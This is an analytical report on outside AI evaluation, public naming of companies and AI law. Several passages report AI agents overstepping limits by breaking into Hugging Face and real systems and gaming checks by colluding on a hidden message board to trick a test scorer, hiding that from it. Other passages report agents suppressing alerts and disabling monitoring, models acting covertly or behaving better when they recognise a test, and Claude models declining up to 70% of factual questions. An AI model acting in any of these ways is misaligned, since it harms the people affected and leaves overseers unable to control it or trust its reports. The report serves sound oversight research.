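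The researchers wrote a short set of principles, including a ban on covert actions and an instruction to report conflicts openly. They trained versions of two OpenAI models to reason about the principles before acting. Then they ran 26 tests that differed from the training situations.

| Share of runs with covert actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

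Both rates fell about thirtyfold, but a few serious failures remained. The models also often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert behaviour. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a hypothetical model acts covertly in 20% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests and takes the rest to be real, its measured rate is 12.8%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The model would look much safer, even though its behaviour in situations it takes to be real had not changed.

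The result also came from experimental versions of the models, so it showed that a kind of training could work, at least in tests, but not that the change had reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI said it had taken separate steps to make GPT-5 less deceptive.

### Two competitors test each other's models

In an unusual exchange in early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August. Both companies had the skill and computing power that many outside evaluators lack, and neither relied on the other for income.

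Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were as well aligned as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with drug production, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

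OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had launched three weeks earlier, improved on several of these faults, including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. This was probably true, but GPT-5 was in development long before Anthropic finished its tests. It is hard to find a model change that either company credited to the other's results. The exchange gave the public two assessments by people who understood the technology and had no reason to flatter the developer, although, as competitors, they had an interest in finding faults.

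The exchange also depended on the two companies remaining willing to cooperate. At the start of that August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, though it could have refused.

### An investigation inside OpenAI

The public got its clearest view of how such an arrangement works in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated on OpenAI's premises. They published the terms of their engagement, as OpenAI (2026) had said in July they would, and those terms were narrow.

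*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on cybersecurity tests they were supposed to take separately, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They went to some lengths to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

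The investigators based this on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and on conversations with staff. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. Even so, the terms excluded a good deal:

- **Other dates.** Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Agents had used such message boards in training since May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
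- **Safeguards and repairs.** The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which California disputes in a lawsuit over the break-in, or whether the planned fixes would work.
- **OpenAI's own account.** Greenblatt writes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but the investigators say in their opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense, by METR's estimate. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had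 played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as the outside report, and listed many changes to how the company develops and tests its models.

| Area | Already in place by late August | Still in progress |
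|---|---|---|
| Training | A pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run still on hold | Training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible |
| Monitoring | Checks on the written reasoning of powerful models whenever they use tools in training or tests | Automatic shutdown for severe problems |
| Security | More controls to keep risky work off the internet | More isolated computers for running code that a model writes |
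| Response | Automated alerts to staff, who should pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe problem within 30 minutes | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can approve a restart |

These measures go well beyond a promise to do better, and the pause delayed OpenAI's research at what it called significant cost. But the incident, rather than the outside investigation, seems to have prompted them. OpenAI attributed the stronger safeguards to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI also had strong reason to act before the investigators arrived, because its agents had broken into another company. Greenblatt claims only that the investigation partly informed OpenAI's report.

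OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used this incident to improve its monitoring, so the next one may be harder to catch. An outside team could test the monitoring on new kinds of misbehaviour, but METR and Redwood's agreement did not include such a test.

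Lack of information was only part of the problem. In late May, one of OpenAI's own teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the first security alert in July did not know how significant this was. An outside evaluator with access in May might have given a stronger warning, or might have written a private report that reached the same leaders no sooner.

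### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has a longer relationship with Anthropic, which publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. METR reads the argument and the evidence, including some that isn't public, and publishes a verdict.

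The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on unredacted drafts, and METR and Anthropic both revised their documents during the review. METR noted that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the later one. These are changes to documents rather than models, though a more accurate risk report could affect which safeguards Anthropic thinks it needs.

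In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from a model automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). An updated edition of METR's review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept that conclusion.

#### The October review

The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

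The difference between those two reasons for low risk matters because limited ability offers less protection with each new model, while a good safeguard could carry over to the next one. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

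#### What Anthropic did

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September, so the published review can't have caused the change, although Anthropic may have seen a draft and the earlier reviews may have helped. Сизов's article on a Ukrainian technology site, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether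 it thinks a redaction is justified.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed some of their training to work on safety. She links the slowdowns to the year's series of incidents.

The effect most clearly due to an outside evaluator came from Anthropic's preparation for METR, not from anything METR wrote. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material to share with METR in August found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

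This is strong evidence of cause, because the company volunteered a detail that made its first search look careless. Anthropic told everyone affected, and the public got a more accurate count. A company has to find an incident before it can fix or learn from it, though the discovery did not by itself make the models safer.

#### When the test itself does harm

Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

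Giving evaluators early access to a powerful enough model with its safeguards off can therefore be dangerous in itself. The institute made the clearest immediate change when it stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic responded by studying the transcripts in detail and publishing its findings on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

### Deep access with the evidence removed

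METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR received extensive private data for the assessment, much more than it had for the October review of misalignment. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

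Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

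In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. However, it disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had.

The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied a good deal:

| Assessment | What METR used | What the developer could do to the text |
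|---|---|---|
| Risks at four companies, February and March | Non-public information from each company | Approve what METR could disclose |
| OpenAI's agents, August | Transcripts and conversations with staff | Redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact; Anthropic did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Redact any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

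The first row refers to a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR now puts a statement like this at the top of its reports. These statements are useful, but they can't help when a developer vetoes an entire report, because nobody outside would see it.

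### Whether evaluators can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

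METR's published verdicts seem independent of the developers it works with. In May it told Anthropic that an argument about catastrophic risk lacked adequate support, and in October it criticised the company's methods while Anthropic still held a veto. But METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits to get any access, and an evaluator that refuses such limits too often may not be invited back.

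Brundage and colleagues recommend rules that would reduce this dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions, and its board would receive the full version even when the public got a shorter one. These rules would help, but for now a company can decline to hire an auditor that insists on them.

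Even independent evaluators would face problems. Cotra, who works at METR and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, warns that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may also have learned in training to score well on the tests, in which case a fully independent evaluator could still give false reassurance.

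#### How much access a useful check needs

More access helps with some of these problems. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. In their own simulations, Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to detect lies by four large language models. Detection depended on some view of the model's internal workings, but deeper access added little. With new kinds of lies, more access did not always help, while more computing power did.

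These were controlled experiments, in which the researchers already knew which answers were lies. Still, they suggest that a developer could give some groups limited access instead of giving one group full access and the rest none. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger group of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. An embedded team can better investigate an incident or judge whether a company's monitoring works. Outside groups with limited access could repeat tests on each new version, with less risk to trade secrets.

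Checking a particular fix often requires even less access. Apollo had already written the scenarios in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people, and it could have run them on the final version through the ordinary API. The agreement between a developer and an evaluator could reserve time for a retest and let the evaluator publish the scores from before and after the fix, even if the developer kept the details of the fix secret.

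## What public naming has done in other industries

Most of the AI cases lack a comparison group good enough to separate the effect of publicity from other influences on the company. Researchers who study workplaces, restaurants, polluters and governments have had more data and, in one case, something close to an experiment.

### Fines just above and just below $40,000

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. Each release named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the practice "regulation by shaming".

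The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but newspapers were far more likely to hear about the larger fine. OSHA kept the rule internal, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just under the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that fines clustered there.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used a regression discontinuity design to compare later inspections near employers on either side of the cutoff. He focused on other workplaces in the same industry because their managers and workers were the most likely to see the news.

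The regional offices did not follow the cutoff strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Within 5 km of an employer just over the cutoff, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than near an employer just under it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. That is a 73% drop from the roughly 2.3 that inspectors would otherwise have found. The effect was smaller over wider areas, according to the online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*.

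| Other workplaces in the same industry | Fewer violations per inspection | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 36% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

These estimates are imprecise. Judging by their standard errors, the true fall within 5 km could be as small as about 20%, and the fall within 50 km could be anywhere from about 8% to 52%. But the basic finding held up well in Johnson's tests. In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) reported that the effect vanished when he moved the cutoff to fines that triggered no publicity, and that workplaces in other industries did not improve.

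The draft also reported 47% fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents near employers just over the cutoff. Serious accidents are rare, so this estimate is much less reliable. Adjusted for the many cases in which OSHA issued no release, it would mean that each press release prevented more accidents than would have happened without it, which is impossible. Accidents may have fallen, but by less than the estimate implies.

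Johnson's best-known estimate is that one press release reduced violations as much as 210 inspections would. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) gives the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and violations at them fell by 30%. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These rounded numbers give about 194 inspections (311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48), so Johnson presumably used more exact ones. The uncertainty in the 30% alone allows a result anywhere from about 50 to 340 inspections.

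The calculation also includes a press release's effect on neighbouring workplaces, but includes an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. OSHA couldn't have replaced inspections with press releases, because each of these press releases followed an inspection and a fine.

Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA before the policy, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with fewer injuries. That is a fair objection to a simple before-and-after comparison, but it is weaker here because those other things should have been about the same on both sides of the cutoff.

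### Why the neighbours improved

The evidence is weaker for the employers that OSHA named. They had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than employers just under the cutoff. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64, which could easily be chance in so small a sample.

The AI cases are mostly about whether the named company changed, so they may miss an effect on companies that fear being named next.

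Employers near the publicised one improved where unions were strong, but in counties with few unionised workplaces the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Johnson's explanation is that workers can use bad publicity to argue for safer conditions only if they have bargaining power. Employers improved their compliance with rules the press release had not mentioned as well as those it had, which suggests they were doing more than fixing the faults OSHA had just publicised.

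*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examined 554 OSHA press releases. It compared counties where a fine had crossed the cutoff for a press release with counties in the same state where one had fallen short. After a release, workers in the same industry nearby sent OSHA about 15% more tips. Inspections prompted by tips rose by about 14%, and OSHA found more violations.

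Tips increased significantly only when the news media covered the release, and the effect faded after about six months. The improvement Johnson found lasted at least three years, so extra tips can't fully explain it. The tips do show how much the publicity relied on OSHA, because a worker who read about a fine knew whom to tell, and the agency could send an inspector.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

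In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's study of the cards, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), became a standard example of disclosure that works. It found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades. By comparing the county with the rest of California, it also estimated that grading had reduced hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%.

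The hospital result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more hospital data and added data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent benefit.

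Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the county's grades might have influenced its neighbours. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) object in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that one county's window cards would then have had to cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once.

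The end of the outbreak seems a likelier explanation. The cards may still have improved health. A few outbreaks account for most hospitalisations, and Ho and colleagues concede that methods strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss even a substantial benefit. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study that compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state and found evidence in favour of grading.

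Restaurant grades can improve without kitchens getting cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

The evidence that customers react is firmer. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive another.

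### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Private organisations can also name companies publicly. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that help investors choose "socially responsible" companies. They expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. They used the rating agency's expansion to many more companies to compare poorly rated companies with those that had better ratings or none.

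The poorly rated companies later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. The difference came mainly from companies that could improve cheaply and from those in heavily regulated industries. A company that regulators already watch has more to lose from a reputation for pollution, so even here some of the pressure may have come from the government.

How much good a rating can do depends on how well it reflects the harm. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007) checked the ratings of KLD, a firm that scored companies' social responsibility for investors. KLD's negative marks summarised a company's past pollution fairly well and were linked to slightly more pollution later. Its positive marks did not accurately predict pollution or violations, so a company could have received praise without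 being any cleaner.

### Governments named for human rights abuses

Naming has worked less well against governments. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared the human rights records of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 with the criticism they received from campaign groups, the news media and international organisations. After being singled out, governments reduced some violations but continued or even increased others.

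One reason Hafner-Burton gives is that governments are better able to stop some kinds of abuse than others. A president can restore an opposition party's legal status with a signature but may not control what happens in every police station. Someone who looked only at the parties' legal status would record a success even if police abuse continued.

The study had no equivalent of OSHA's cutoff. Critics tend to name governments whose abuses are already getting worse, and naming a government may expose more of its abuses. Either could make criticism look harmful when it had no effect or even helped slightly. The political scientist Jack Snyder (2019) describes the wider research on shaming and human rights as mixed. He says the effects depend on the circumstances and the causes are hard to sort out.

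The effect of public criticism also depends on who makes it. UChicago News' *When does shaming work* reports that governments have the most influence when they shame an ally, but rarely want to damage the relationship. They condemn adversaries more readily, but this often backfires. Something similar may apply to companies, which have more reason to listen to their own customers than to critics they regard as hostile.

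### Which conditions AI developers meet

Together, these studies suggest that public naming works best when the measure is simple, customers can leave, someone repeats the measurement, and an enforcer can act on the results. None of the studies tested these conditions separately.

A restaurant's hygiene grade is a simple measure that diners can understand without knowing microbiology. A few AI faults are almost as easy to grasp, such as how often software gets a woman's gender wrong or whether Grok's public account will digitally undress someone in a photograph. These are also among the cases where retests found the largest improvements. Sycophancy and bad advice to teenagers are harder to score, and evaluators have not agreed on standard tests for them, so a developer can dispute the method.

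Customers can leave an AI developer easily, since switching chatbots takes a minute and a business can often move to another supplier. But while restaurant customers want to avoid food poisoning, many AI users like the behaviour that evaluators criticise. Examples include GPT-4o's admirers and the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos.

Employees may be a better source of pressure, since skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and Johnson's results depended on workers with bargaining power. But those workers were demanding protection for themselves, whereas engineers at AI companies are usually being asked to stand up for other people.

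OSHA and county health departments keep inspecting under rules that change slowly, so employers and restaurant owners can expect inspectors to notice whether conditions have improved. AI developers release new models every few months, but few outside evaluators repeat a test with the same prompts and means of access. Even the AI scorecards have changed their criteria between editions.

Frequent releases could also make fixes more likely, though. Chatterji and Toffel found that companies improved more where improvement was cheap, and a developer that is already training its next model may be able to include a fix at little extra cost. An evaluator who published results from the same test on the day of every major release would give the developer a reason to include one.

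The workplace and restaurant cases differ most from AI in having an enforcer. A public agency took the measurements, arranged the publicity and could punish a bad result. Johnson measured what a press release adds to a system of inspections and fines. Neither his study nor the research on restaurant grades can show what publicity would achieve without such a system.

Publicity from a regulator can stop for political reasons. Safety+Health reports that the first Trump administration ended the OSHA policy. Humber found that the agency had published no press releases since 16 January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office (*When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, 2025). OSHA was naming employers again by February 2026 (*News Releases*, 2026). Campaign groups and journalists don't need a government's permission to publish, but they can't fine a developer or demand its records.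 In that respect they are more like the rating agency that Chatterji and Toffel studied, or the human rights campaigners that Hafner-Burton studied.

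## What laws and lawsuits add

OSHA could back its press releases with inspectors and fines. In the summer of 2025, published tests of chatbots had little such backing, because few American laws covered what a chatbot tells a child or how a developer tests a powerful model. By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed such laws, and at least 12 US states had sued OpenAI or the companies behind Grok.

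### What four laws require

| Law | Outside evaluation | Disclosure | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No, but a developer must say how far it used any | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Only to follow its own framework |
| California's SB 243 (January 2026) | No | Its protocol on suicide and self-harm | Yes, for companion chatbots |
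| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Much like SB 53 | Much like SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (August 2025) | Usually, for companies that sign the code of practice | Mostly to regulators | Yes, to reduce the most serious risks |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

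SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Flattery, dieting advice and photographs edited to undress people fall far below that threshold, so a test that found a model producing them would not show a breach of the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 243 deals more directly with the faults that campaign groups test for. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users to a crisis service. They must also remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per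 violation.

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, and a court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is one. Even if it is, a poor test score would not settle a case, because the law requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm but sets no success rate. The law has no equivalent rule for eating disorders or drugs, two of the three subjects in *Fake Friend*. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens named a crisis hotline in 23% of its answers to the 201 crisis prompts, but in 77% of its answers to the prompts about suicide and self-harm. A family's lawyer could still point to the answers about suicide that named no hotline.

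New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to closely follow California's SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and sets a higher maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

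The EU AI Act is the strictest of the four. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't specify who must do the evaluating, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 largely does. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access after the release.

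The code focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot helping one girl hide an eating disorder from her parents doesn't obviously fall under any of these risks.

No one appears to have been fined under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York could not have imposed a fine yet, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August. Those powers allow the Commission to test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

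### Chatbots that fall outside the law

Britain's Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed before chatbots became common, does not cover all of them. The act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the act does not regulate a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. If such a chatbot encouraged a teenager to starve herself, the company could therefore be acting lawfully, even though the same words might be unlawful in another user's post.

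The gap is wider in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group, which lobbies for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Companies would have to evaluate the risks to minors and publish the results.

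Three broader bills on the most powerful models were before Congress or in draft in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go beyond that:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
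- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions did to third parties.

The last of these would remove an evaluator's need for an invitation, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

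### How publications end up in court

Without a law written for chatbots, state attorneys general have mostly relied on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading customers. If a company advertises a protection and an outside tester shows that it fails, the state has evidence that the advertisement was false and does not have to prove that the failure injured a particular child.

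| Suit, 2026 | Main allegation | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents | OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach |
| California against OpenAI, 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | OpenAI's reports on its agents |
| Oregon against OpenAI, 17 November | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for children | Common Sense Media's tests and, according to CCDH, *Fake Friend* |
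| Oregon and Virginia against Musk's companies, 23 November | The companies launched Grok's image tools without standard safeguards | CCDH's research, according to CCDH |

The second column contains what the states say. No judge or jury had decided whether any of it was true.

#### Oregon's case about ChatGPT

Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI relied heavily on outside evidence. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in the state had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) describes how the complaint uses Common Sense Media's findings about unreliable age prediction and missing crisis resources. Common Sense Media published those findings on 7 October, less than six weeks before Oregon sued.

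CCDH's influence on Oregon's lawsuit is less certain. In the press release that Newsroom America carried, the group says *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" and mentions that ChatGPT wrote suicide notes, which *Fake Friend* also reported. That fits CCDH's account, but CCDH has an interest in appearing influential, and Oregon might well have sued without its study. Eight other states had sued the month before, and Florida had sued in June.

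An allegation can also go beyond the results of the test it relies on. According to OPB, Oregon officials allege that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In the outside tests, some parents did receive alerts, and OpenAI will probably point this out.

Oregon is asking for at least $2.035 billion in damages, extra penalties for each wilful violation, and a court order requiring stronger safeguards. A court could award much less or nothing.

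#### The suits over Grok

Virginia's complaint alleges that Musk's companies removed "industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The companies did not respond to a request for comment. To prove the allegation, the state would have to show what safeguards the rest of the industry used. Reuters' test would help, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the requests that Grok granted.

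CCDH says Virginia is using its research too. CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images would be striking evidence, but the defence could challenge its broad definition of the term. A court would probably learn more from the individual images and from the companies' internal messages about why they launched the feature.

Oregon is also suing for the companies' profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*). If a court ordered the companies to give up those profits, the publicity that brought new users to Grok would no longer be an advantage.

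#### California's case about OpenAI's agents

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's agents came from OpenAI itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27.

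OpenAI may be able to explain the difference, for example if it counted several related events as one in its public reports or was still preparing to publish the others. But if California's figures are right and comparable, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. METR and Redwood Research could not have made that comparison, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only one week in July.

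OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own practices.

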